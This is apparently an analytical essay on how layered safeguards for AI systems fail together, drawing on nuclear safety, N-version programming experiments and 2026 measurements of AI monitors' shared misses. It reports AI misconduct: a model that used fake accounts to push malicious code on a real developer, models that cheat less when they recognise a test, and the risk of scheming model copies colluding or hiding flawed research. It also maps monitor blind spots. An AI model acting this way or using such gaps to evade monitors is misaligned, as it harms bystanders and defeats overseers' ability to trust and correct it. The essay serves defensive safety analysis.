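A commenter on an AI safety forum objected to this line of research, arguing that how often failures coincide on their own hardly matters because an intelligent adversary can make normally unrelated failures happen at the same time. The commenter thought AI safety should borrow only from fields that deal with such adversaries, although studying correlations might help with current systems.

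The objection is right about measured rates, because a joint miss rate from ordinary test cases is an average over those cases, and an adversary would pick unusual ones. But shared weaknesses still matter, because an adversary has to exploit a shared weakness only once to get past both safeguards. Otherwise it has to succeed twice, with a chance of exposure each time. So an analyst still needs to know which weaknesses safeguards share, but has to search for them deliberately rather than rely on a random sample.

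### Meltdowns, coups and plane crashes

Shlegeris designs and evaluates safeguards against models that may be trying to subvert them. In an essay on whether an AI takeover would be like a nuclear meltdown, a coup or a plane crash, Shlegeris reviewed the fields that AI safety could borrow from.

Shlegeris disagrees with the many AI safety researchers who treat safety engineering, the field that covers meltdowns and plane crashes, as the closest analogy to AI safety. They choose it because it is methodical at arguing that a system is very unlikely to fail, and he agrees that it is probably the most methodical field at this. But engineering disasters usually come from unexpected interactions between fairly well-understood parts of a complicated system. An AI deployment has fewer parts, if a whole model counts as one, and people understand them much less. Safety engineering also "mostly isn't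 adversarial", and adversarial failures are a large part of what worries Shlegeris. Books about wars and coups gave him some broad ideas about when one group can control another, but few specific lessons, because the settings are so different.

He finds the closest match in protection against insiders, such as bank tellers who might steal from customers or programmers who might sabotage their employer's code. An organisation has to give these people access to get useful work done, and risks someone abusing that access. An AI developer has some advantages over an ordinary employer, because it can watch everything a model does at work and the model can't talk to its colleagues outside work.

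For counting failures, the most important difference between employees and copies of one AI model is that the copies are likely to have the same goals. If 1 percent of a company's employees are spies and a random colleague reviews each sensitive change, the author and the reviewer will both be spies about once in 10,000 changes. If there is a 1 percent chance that an AI model is scheming, and copies of it write and review the changes, there is also about a 1 percent chance that both the author and the reviewer are scheming, so the review adds almost no protection. Shlegeris notes that nobody expects 90 percent of a large company's staff to be spies, but that it is quite plausible for an AI to scheme consistently.

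This supports counting shared causes. It helps less with deciding how high the count should be, because the fields that deal with adversaries have weaker methods for showing that their defences are sufficient. As far as Shlegeris can tell, organisations judge protection against insiders with checklists, common sense and some mock attacks. A partial exception is the use of game theory to plan security. For example, Los Angeles airport randomised where it placed its security resources to minimise the risk from a terrorist who chose the best response to its strategy. But that approach requires a good idea of what the attacker can do, which AI developers mostly lack, and Shlegeris doesn't know of anyone who has used it to show that they met a safety obligation.

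### The design-basis threat

Counting causes also requires a limit on how capable the adversary is assumed to be. Without one, an analyst can always imagine an adversary that could defeat every safeguard at once, which would give every system a count of zero. Nuclear security sets this kind of limit with the design-basis threat, which describes the attack that a plant's guards and barriers must be able to defeat.

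The NRC's rule on sabotage, which Shlegeris quotes, covers a violent assault by one or more groups through one or more entrances. The attackers have military training, are willing to die, and can identify the equipment that matters. They carry automatic weapons and explosives and may have vehicles. An insider may help them passively, by supplying information, or actively, by opening doors and disabling alarms. The rule also covers insider threats, vehicle bombs on land and water, and cyberattacks. The quoted text doesn't give the number of attackers. Shlegeris wanted to know whether a plant must hold out against ten or a thousand, and thinks the figure is classified.

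The rule describes an attacker, and the plant must withstand whatever failures that attacker could cause. If an insider can switch off the alarms, the plant has to cope without them, whether that means one failed component or twenty. Inspectors test this by staging attacks. They first work through scenarios on a model of the site, then send in a mock force that tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. In fault-tree terms, the mock attackers are trying to complete a cut set, and they can choose the least protected one.

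An AI version could draw partly on a plan that Google DeepMind published in June 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*, reports that the company will treat its AI agents as potential rogue insiders, while allowing for their ability to act faster and on a larger scale than any employee. The plan's three categories of threat are loss of control, sabotage of the work the agents do, and direct harm such as destroying critical assets.

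| What the nuclear rule describes | What an AI version could specify |
|---|---|
| The size of the attack and how many groups take part | How many copies of the model run at once, and whether they can coordinate |
| Training, determination and knowledge of the plant | The model's skills, what it knows about the safeguards, and how much it risks by getting caught |
| Weapons, explosives and vehicles | Permissions, tools, network access and time before a person steps in |
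| Active or passive help from inside | Whether AI monitors on the same base model, or an employee, might help or keep quiet |
| Assaults, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks | The kinds of harm in scope, such as sabotaged research or stolen access keys |

For the coding agent, the company might claim that its safeguards would prevent serious damage even if 1,000 copies with an ordinary engineer's permissions cooperated over a weekend and both monitors stayed silent. A reviewer could do more with that claim than with "we can survive two failures", because a red team could act out the conditions it specifies. The company would have to revise the claim whenever it gave the agent new permissions or replaced the agent with a more capable model.

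This approach also has weaknesses. The NRC sets the threat for American nuclear plants, but an AI company would at first define the threat itself and might choose a weak one. Safeguards designed for too weak a threat would fail against a stronger one, as the seawall at Fukushima failed against a tsunami larger than it was designed for. The company would also have good reason to keep some details secret, which would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether the threat was realistic. And the company has to rely on tests of the model to describe what it can do and how it tends to behave.

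### Evaluation awareness as a shared cause

Those tests may share the weakness that models increasingly recognise them. In AISI's pre-release testing of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The finding comes from a wider study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

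A model may consider that it is being tested without behaving better because of it, and there is less evidence about behaviour. Anthropic examined the model's internals during its own audits and linked awareness of testing to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a direct comparison using Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. On a task that invited cheating, it cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line reduced its predecessor's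 cheating only from 57 percent to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one task and one unusually obvious hint.

If the effect is real and common, it could weaken several kinds of evidence at once. The results of an alignment assessment would look better than they should. So would the results of testing an AI monitor with the model as the attacker, if the model recognised the test and held back. A trial period would be less informative if the model mistook it for another test. Developers could then cite all three as separate support in a safety case, even though the same cause had made each look more favourable.

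Extra tests of the same kind then reduce the risk only to a certain level, as extra layers do in the beta-factor model. If there is a 20 percent chance that a badly behaved model recognises all the tests and behaves well throughout, it has at least a 20 percent chance of passing, however many tests the company runs.

The problem has already made some results hard to interpret. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to push malicious code on a real software developer who had nothing to do with the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason is improved training or awareness of being tested. AISI also couldn't rule out that awareness had affected the results of earlier tests of whether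 models would sabotage safety research.

But test awareness doesn't always improve behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran simulated versions of the July test and found that the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation, and attacked them. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real. Good behaviour under the same conditions shouldn't get the same weight, so test awareness is a shared cause that weakens a safety case based on clean test results more than it weakens a reviewer's grounds for rejecting it.

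### Limited covert planning and safeguards outside the model

Defenders of more ordinary methods reply that current models are still bad at planning in secret. Most models work through hard problems in writing, where a monitor can read the reasoning, so their covert plans are roughly limited to what they can work out without writing anything down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that limit for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at tasks of probably 15 to 40 minutes, at which the model succeeds about half the time. AISI also found that models struggle to keep a forbidden subject out of written reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of words, and it still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour takes long reasoning or is hard to conceal, as 凤凰网 reports.

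This is a good reply for now, especially against elaborate, weeks-long schemes, but the limit is rising quickly. Using data up to April 2026, the same forecasters had expected models to pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes around the end of the decade. A company that relies on the limit would have to measure it again for every new model, and 40 minutes is already long enough for a person to plant a flaw in a program.

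Some failures are mistakes rather than attacks. Kahn reports that DeepMind has run a prototype monitor over about a million coding tasks, and that most of the flagged events came from agents misunderstanding instructions or being too eager to finish a job. Ordinary redundancy works reasonably well against such mistakes because the agent isn't trying to exploit gaps in the safeguards. A developer that planned only for a scheming model could neglect these everyday failures.

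A more durable reply is to use some safeguards that don't depend on any model's judgement, like the simple guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. AISI had given its agents internet access for the July test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter control of that access among the changes AISI made before resuming most of its testing, and states the principle that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. A blocked connection would have protected the developer whatever Mythos 5 believed about the simulation. A model might still find a security flaw in the blocking software, but that would take a different skill from fooling a monitor, so the two safeguards would have fewer causes of failure in common.

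Such guards don't help against subtly bad work, though. Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, told Kahn that an agent could sabotage research by presenting flawed results persuasively and hiding the flaws. DeepMind's plan lists this among the hardest threats to detect. A persuasive report might mislead a human reviewer and two AI monitors alike. Having someone repeat the experiment without seeing the report would remove this shared cause of failure, but adding a third monitor of the same report would not.

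## Evidence from software and reactors on joint failures

Having someone else repeat an experiment helps only if they are unlikely to make the original mistake. People who work separately can still go wrong in the same place. Software engineers and nuclear regulators have recorded how often this happens, and their records are some of the best evidence on how much a second safeguard adds when there is no adversary.

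### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In the late 1970s, computer scientists began to promote N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the programs and takes a vote on their outputs. They expected programs written separately to fail independently. By the mid-1980s, Airbus was using two versions to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and Swedish railways were using two versions for signals.

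The best-known test of that expectation is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification and told them not to discuss it with each other. The specification called for a program that would read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each of the 27 programs had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Knight and Leveson then ran them all on the same million random inputs and checked the results against a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

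Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while their individual failure rates would predict about 126 if failures were independent. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, where independence would predict less than one. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

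The overlap in failures was very uneven. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and a California program failed on all of them. Another Virginia program failed on 53 inputs and shared only two of those failures with any California program.

Some of the shared failures occurred because students had the same gap in understanding. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, which is zero or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several mistakes that others also made.

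Adding a second program greatly reduced failures in the experiment, although the experiment is sometimes taken as a reason to give up on redundancy. Across all 351 possible pairs, both programs failed on an average of 13 inputs per million, compared with 702 for the average single program. A second program therefore cut the failure rate about 54-fold, but it would have cut it about 1,900-fold if the programs had failed independently. An engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the joint failure rate by a factor of about 36.

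### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist and leading advocate of the technique, and three of his former students attacked the study. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that the students who wrote the programs had followed no required development standards, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for programs to differ. They also pointed to their own experiment with six programs, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

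Knight and Leveson replied that this last figure measures the wrong thing. A vote compares outputs, so what matters is whether programs fail on the same input, which can happen even when their faults are quite different. Knight and Leveson found no sign in the UCLA papers that anyone had tested for this. They also noted that their own programs failed less often than those in an earlier UCLA experiment that had published a failure rate. The newer UCLA specification, they added, was 64 pages long partly because it prescribed the algorithms, which left programmers less freedom.

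Their strongest answer to the critics was a replication by a NASA-led group that included one of those critics. The group ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Knight and Leveson's experiment largely rules out assuming that programs fail independently, but it doesn't show how much overlap to expect elsewhere. The programmers were students writing programs of a few hundred lines, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they tested. Professionals might share fewer mistakes, or they might share more if students' errors are more random.

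The question has become practical again because language models have made extra versions cheap, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, cites two 2026 preprints that repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI coding agents and found that the agents also often failed together.

### Why separate work fails together

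Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that this could happen without any contact between the programmers, because some inputs are harder than others.

Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Suppose two people write programs entirely separately. On any given input, their failures are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging this over all inputs gives the joint failure rate:

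chance that both fail = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E is the average over inputs, and Var(θ), the variance, measures how much difficulty varies between them. The first term, E[θ]², is the rate at which both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. That is unlikely, so even programs developed entirely separately will probably fail together more often than independence predicts. When the first program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the second program is more likely to fail too.

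For example, suppose that 90 percent of inputs are easy, with θ = 0.01, and 10 percent are hard, with θ = 0.5:

average failure rate = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059

joint rate if independent = 0.059² ≈ 0.0035

actual joint rate = 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² ≈ 0.0251

When the first program fails, the second fails 43 percent of the time, about seven times the 6 percent expected if their failures were independent.

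The same arithmetic applies to safeguards if θ is the chance of missing a harmful case and any one safeguard can stop it.

| Safeguards | Joint miss rate if independent | Actual joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.0035 | 0.0251 |
| 3 | 0.0002 | 0.0125 |
| 4 | 0.00001 | 0.0063 |
| 6 | 0.00000004 | 0.0016 |

Each new safeguard in this model still catches half of the hard cases, so the joint miss rate has no floor, unlike in the beta-factor model. But each one only halves that rate, and six safeguards have an effective number of layers of about 2.3. The rate would have a floor again if some cases defeated every safeguard of this kind (θ = 1).

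The hard inputs don't need to be very hard for this to matter. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and the hardest inputs cause only one program in ten to fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. In their model, reaching that rate takes 17 programs.

Majority voting can also do worse than a single program on hard inputs. If an input defeats 60 percent of programs, a majority of three will be wrong about 65 percent of the time. A developer who blocks an agent's action only when most of its monitors object would have the same problem with the hardest cases. If any one monitor can block the action, three of them miss only 22 percent of such cases.

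### Safeguards that find different things hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that everyone finds the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If the two programs come from different methods, A and B, each method has its own difficulty function:

chance that both fail = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

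The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two methods tend to do badly on the same inputs and negative if each tends to do well where the other does badly. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two different methods could fail together less often than independence predicts.

In the example above, suppose that 10 percent of cases are hard for each of two safeguards, but not necessarily the same 10 percent. Each safeguard still misses 5.9 percent of cases overall.

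| Share of all cases that both find hard | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10% (the same cases) | 0.0251 |
| 5% | 0.0131 |
| 1% | 0.0035 |
| None | 0.0011 |

The 1 percent row matches the result expected if the failures were independent. A pair with no hard cases in common misses about a third as many cases as that, and less than a twentieth as many as a pair with the same hard cases.

The negative correlation in the last row is mostly a theoretical possibility. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that the correlation was positive in the Knight and Leveson data and negative in another experiment, which they describe as rather contrived. They see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project. Still, they expect two different methods to share somewhat fewer failures than two uses of the same method, and so to be more reliable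 as a pair at the same individual failure rates.

They also warn that these results are averages. The average three-program system that Knight and Leveson could have assembled was at least ten times as reliable as the average single program, but some of these systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs. A developer who knows only that two safeguards come from different methods has a reason to prefer them to two similar ones. But to put a joint miss rate in a safety case, the developer has to measure that particular pair.

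### The failed shutdowns at Salem

Mechanical safeguards can also fail together, although wear might seem to make their failures more random than software's. The Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey is an example. Its protection system shut down Unit 1 by cutting the power that held up the control rods, which then fell into the core. The power ran through two circuit breakers in series, and opening either one cut it, so the system could still shut down the reactor if one breaker failed.

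On 22 February 1983 and again three days later, the system signalled both breakers to open, but neither did. The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to improper maintenance, which caused excessive wear in the relays that open the breakers. The NRC (1983) explained in a letter to Senator Joseph Biden that staff had wrongly classified the maintenance as unrelated to safety. The plant's owner said it had been unaware of the manufacturer's 1974 circular on how to do the work. The same poor maintenance disabled both breakers, even though they were separate devices.

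Operators shut the reactor down by hand both times. The first time, an operator did so within seconds of the automatic signal, and the staff who reviewed the event thought the automatic system had worked. They restarted the plant without repairing anything. The second time, the manual shutdown came about half a minute after the signal. The reactor was at low power, so no harm followed. At full power, after a complete loss of the water supply to the steam generators, the operators would have had little more than a minute to prevent damage.

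The breakers themselves could still open. The manual switch opened them because it also triggered a second device in each breaker, called a shunt trip, that the automatic signal didn't use. The NRC later required plants of Salem's type to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip as well.

A major federal study in the 1970s had estimated the chance of a failed shutdown at about 3.6 in 100,000 attempts. Two failures in a row would then be roughly a one-in-a-billion event if the attempts were independent. These attempts were not independent, because the worn relays were still in place three days later.

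### The rule that followed

Regulators had worried about failed shutdowns since the late 1960s. The industry objected that the proposed remedies cost too much for such an improbable event. A new draft rule was about 95 percent complete when the failures at Salem made the work more urgent. In *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram*, a paper sent to the agency's top staff official, Minogue (1983) argued that existing shutdown systems might cope with several random, independent failures but were vulnerable to common-mode failures, and estimated that the changes would cost $3.5 million to $5.5 million per plant.

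The NRC's 1984 rule, *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, requires diversity, so a second copy of the existing equipment would not satisfy it. Every pressurised-water reactor must have equipment that starts the backup water supply and stops the turbine, and that is different from and independent of the shutdown system. Reactors made by Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox also need a second, different shutdown system. After Salem, the NRC staff proposed the same for Westinghouse reactors like Salem's, but the final rule doesn't require it.

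For Westinghouse plants, then, the new equipment mainly limits the damage if the control rods fail to drop. In the NRC's analysis of a severe case at full power, the pressure would peak at about 3,650 pounds per square inch with no shutdown. Stopping the turbine within 30 seconds would lower the peak to about 2,700, well within the range at which emergency cooling could still work. An AI developer could similarly restrict what an agent can reach, so that an attack that gets past every monitor does less harm.

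### Flooded backup power and published beta factors

Fukushima shows that different equipment can still share a cause of failure. The 2011 earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and its emergency diesel generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, the tsunami came over the seawall, and only one of the site's 13 diesel generators kept supplying power. That generator, an air-cooled machine in a separate building at Unit 6, kept Units 5 and 6 safe, but the cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted.

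Two other air-cooled generators stood above the water and survived, but the flood reached the electrical panels that carried their power. It also disabled the batteries at Units 1 and 2. Batteries and diesel generators work in different ways, which protects against a design fault or a fuel shortage, but not against a flood when both depend on equipment in the same basements.

Such disasters are rare, but smaller common-cause failures happen often enough for engineers to estimate beta factors from plant records. Published values for redundant nuclear equipment, such as pumps, valves and diesel generators, mostly fall between about 0.01 and 0.2. Analysts without their own data often start from 0.1. With a beta factor of 0.1, adding a second identical pump would cut the failure rate at most tenfold, or fivefold if the factor were 0.2, however reliable each pump was.

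In the Knight and Leveson data, when one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same input about 1.8 percent of the time, which is near the bottom of the nuclear range. But the overlap between particular pairs ranged from none to complete. An AI developer that borrowed an average beta factor from either field could badly misjudge how often its own two monitors fail together.

### Adding a like safeguard or an unlike one

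Suppose a developer already has one safeguard from the worked example, which misses 5.9 percent of harmful cases. Adding a second would raise the failure count by one, whichever kind it is. The joint miss rate would fall to 2.5 percent if the second safeguard is of the same kind, but to 0.1 percent if it is equally good and tends to miss different cases.

Dung and Mai's preference for unusual weaknesses over common ones holds here even if the safeguard with unusual weaknesses is much worse overall. If its misses are unrelated to which cases are hard for the first safeguard, it adds more than a second safeguard of the first kind as long as it misses fewer than about 43 percent of cases. For example, a crude checker that misses 40 percent would add slightly more than another good safeguard with the same weaknesses as the first.

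This depends on the crude checker not doing especially badly on the hard cases. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a weak method can differ greatly from a strong one and still fail so often on the strong one's hard cases that using the strong method twice would be better. Differences that look impressive may not help either. The students' programs in Virginia and California still failed together, even though the two groups worked 3,000 miles apart.

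Ghanem proposes a direct test for an AI system that checks another's code. The developer divides the checker's miss rate on flaws the first system produced by its miss rate on flaws from other sources. If the checker misses 30 percent of the first system's flaws and 10 percent of the others, the ratio is 3, and the checker is much less useful for this job than its general score suggests. Ghanem argues that conventional analysis tools and formal proofs can restore independence, but only for the kinds of flaw they cover.

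Adding a safeguard of the same kind is still the right choice against some failures. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely linked machines. The pair survived 82 percent of failures caused by software, because many faults appeared only when a machine was in a particular state, and the two machines were in different states. A second copy of an AI monitor on another server would similarly protect the coding-agent company if the first one crashed. The company would need a different kind of safeguard against attacks that the monitor reads and judges harmless.

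## How often AI monitors miss the same cases

The coding-agent company must choose between a second AI monitor and a cruder safeguard that works differently. Yang (2026) tested both kinds in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, using the same 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database or publishing a password. According to the test's labels, the correct response is to block 560 of these actions, allow 379 and warn about 180.

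The cruder safeguard was a rule layer of 174 text patterns, which flagged any action that matched one. The four AI monitors were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. They saw only the proposed action, without the agent's reasoning, and could answer "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", which sent the action to a person.

Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 10.5 percent. If their misses were independent, they would share about six, or 1.1 percent of all the actions. They shared 29, or 5.2 percent, so when one monitor missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. The rule layer on its own missed more than either monitor, 13.4 percent, but it shared only seven misses with Opus, or 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their misses were independent.

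### The effective number of layers

Yang calculates the effective number of layers directly from these miss rates:

effective number of layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For two layers, it is the square root of their product. If n layers miss independently, their joint miss rate is gⁿ and the formula gives n. Haiku and Opus have the same miss rate, so g is simply 59/560:

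ln(29/560) / ln(59/560) = (−2.961) / (−2.250) ≈ 1.32

The second monitor therefore adds about a third of a layer.

When the layers have different miss rates, the result stays above 1 even if the weaker layer adds nothing. Suppose one layer misses 50 percent of cases and another misses 10 percent, all of which the first also misses. The joint miss rate is 10 percent and g is about 0.224, which gives 1.54. This minimum is the floor:

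floor = ln(lowest miss rate in the stack) / ln(g)

A stack that scores 1.54 when its floor is also 1.54 has gained nothing from its second layer, so the score is hard to interpret without the floor.

The next table uses Yang's strict definition of a miss, which includes "review" because the monitor didn't itself stop the action. The failure counts assume that any one layer can block an action.

| Stack | Failure count | Dangerous actions that every layer missed, out of 560 | Effective number of layers | Floor |
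|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI monitors | 1 | 27 to 53 | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Three Claude monitors | 2 | 32 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| Four AI monitors | 3 | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rule layer and one AI monitor | 1 | 7 to 14 | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |
| Rule layer and four AI monitors | 4 | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

If the four monitors had missed independently, they would all have missed less than one of the 560 actions. They missed 19. The rule layer let through fewer than that with any single monitor as its partner, although such a pair has a failure count of one and the four monitors have a count of three. A reviewer who ranked these stacks by failure count would put them in the wrong order. (The figure for all five layers depends on only two actions, so it is very rough.)

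### Where the rule layer fails

The dangerous actions came from three collections. The rule layer's developers tuned it on the first and added rules when cases in the second exposed gaps. It missed about 6 percent of the dangerous actions in each of these two collections. The third covered areas the rules weren't written for, such as cloud accounts, software build systems and package supply chains, and the rule layer missed 46 of its 87 dangerous actions (52.9 percent). Because the rules match text patterns, they catch only what someone thought to write a pattern for, whereas an AI monitor can often recognise an unfamiliar command as dangerous.

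A safeguard that is nearly independent of its partner can therefore still add little protection. If it misses 53 percent of cases, it will miss about half of the cases its partner misses. Under the strict definition, pairing the rule layer with one monitor beat pairing two monitors in all 12 of Yang's comparisons on the second collection, but in only one of 12 on the unfamiliar collection.

An extra set of cloud rules cut the rule layer's overall miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent but didn't solve this problem. All four AI monitors had already caught every additional action the rules caught in the unfamiliar collection, and the rules closed no gap in any stack of three monitors. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a fifth fewer misses to a customer whose joint miss rate would not change.

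Yang also ran the rule layer and the Claude monitors on about 600 risky scripts that another team had collected. Every layer missed most of them. Pairs that included the rule layer scored roughly midway between their floor and full independence. That was better than the pairs of AI monitors, but much worse than the rule-layer pairs had scored on the original actions.

### Why low correlation doesn't establish independence

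Yang found no statistically significant correlation for the pairs that included the rule layer. The misses may be independent, or there may have been too few joint misses to show a connection.

To tell these apart, Yang ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out any connection large enough to matter. To pass, a pair's data had to show that a miss by one layer changed the odds of a miss by the other by less than a factor of two in either direction. None of the four pairs passed. For the rule layer and GPT-5.5, the data were consistent with anything from a threefold reduction in the odds to a tenfold increase. All four pairs passed a looser test, but Yang discarded it because GPT-5.5 and Sonnet also passed, even though their misses clearly overlapped.

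A developer could avoid assuming that the layers are independent by claiming only the joint miss rate it measured. Seven joint misses in 560 test actions give a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 2.6 percent, so a cautious developer would use 2.6 percent for that pair in its safety case. The test actions would still have to resemble real ones.

### When a monitor sends the action to a person

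GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more than any other layer. If those answers count as catches, its miss rate is 1.4 percent, easily the lowest of the four monitors. Under the strict definition, which counts them as misses, its miss rate is 9.8 percent, which is ordinary for the group.

Counting "review" as a catch changed five of Yang's conclusions, each time in GPT-5.5's favour. For example, GPT-5.5 appeared to catch 21 dangerous actions that all three Claude monitors missed, but it blocked only 13 of them and referred the other eight to a person.

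Which definition is right depends on the human reviewer, and Yang had no data on human reviewers. In the coding-agent example, even a "block" verdict only sends the action to the reviewer. The company would need to know both how often all the automated layers miss an action they should flag and how often the reviewer wrongly approves a flagged action. If it counted every flag as a catch, it would assume the reviewer never makes a mistake.

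### Answers from a different model version

Yang sent the actions to Opus 5 in 112 batches, but an older model, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of them. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was the model name recorded with each response. Opus 4.8 judged 79 percent of the dangerous actions in the unfamiliar collection and 32 percent of those in the collection used to tune the rules. Yang had planned to analyse only answers from whichever model gave the most, but this would have left 279 of the 560 dangerous actions, so the main results include answers from both.

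A change of version can greatly affect a monitor's miss rate. With "review" counted as a catch, Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a separate run. The change of model doesn't explain all of that difference, since an earlier run that Yang's records attribute to Sonnet 4.6 missed 38. The overlap in misses was more stable than the miss rates. In every run, the AI monitors shared many of their misses with each other and few with the rule layer.

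The model behind a monitor could therefore change without the system's developer doing anything, and the joint miss rate in the safety case would then have been measured on a monitor that was no longer running. The change could even leave two supposedly different monitors running on the same model. Developers can guard against this with fairly little effort by recording which model answers each call and repeating the tests when it changes.

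### Shared difficulty and other safeguards

Yang's results don't establish why the AI monitors miss the same actions. One possible reason is that some actions are harder for all the monitors to catch, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Yang estimated that difficulty accounts for 32 to 62 percent of the excess joint misses, depending on how one measures difficulty and defines a miss.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found a larger role for difficulty in a different setting. They studied seven safeguards around a single chatbot model. Among the fifteen pairs that didn't include the strongest safeguard, the correlations between misses ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. (An earlier version of the study, which Yang uses for comparison, reported 0.30 to 0.75.) The safeguards may share weaknesses, but the same requests also tended to succeed when the model had no safeguards.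 When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated their test on the unprotected model, the results of the separate runs had an average correlation of 0.62 with each other.

Adjusting for how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected model reduced the average correlation among those fifteen pairs by 71 percent, from 0.585 to 0.171. On a second model with stronger safety training, the same adjustment reduced it by only 34 percent. A raw correlation is therefore weak evidence that two safeguards share a flaw, although the joint miss rate is just as bad whatever causes it. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. If two safeguards miss the same requests because those requests are difficult, replacing one safeguard with a similar one from another supplier probably won't fix the problem.

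### Nine judges worth about two votes

Many developers use panels of AI models to judge other models' answers, and researchers have measured how much these judges' errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The main test had 1,000 items, and the correct answer to each was the majority view of 100 people.

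The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. Kohli used this to calculate an effective number of votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

At that correlation, no number of judges could provide more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, effective votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, barely more often than the best single judge, at 71.8 percent. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 percent.

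Kohli's number measures how much independent information the votes contain, while Yang's is calculated from how often all the layers fail together. Kohli's number for the nine-judge panel is 2.18 votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, so Yang's formula gives about 2.6 layers for the same panel. Yang's number is more relevant to a stack in which any one safeguard can block an action.

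Kohli's most useful result for a safety case may be that 9.1 percent of the judges' unanimous answers were wrong. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and if they had been independent, only about 0.02 percent of those answers would have been wrong. A reviewer should therefore not treat unanimous approval from AI monitors as near proof that an action is harmless.

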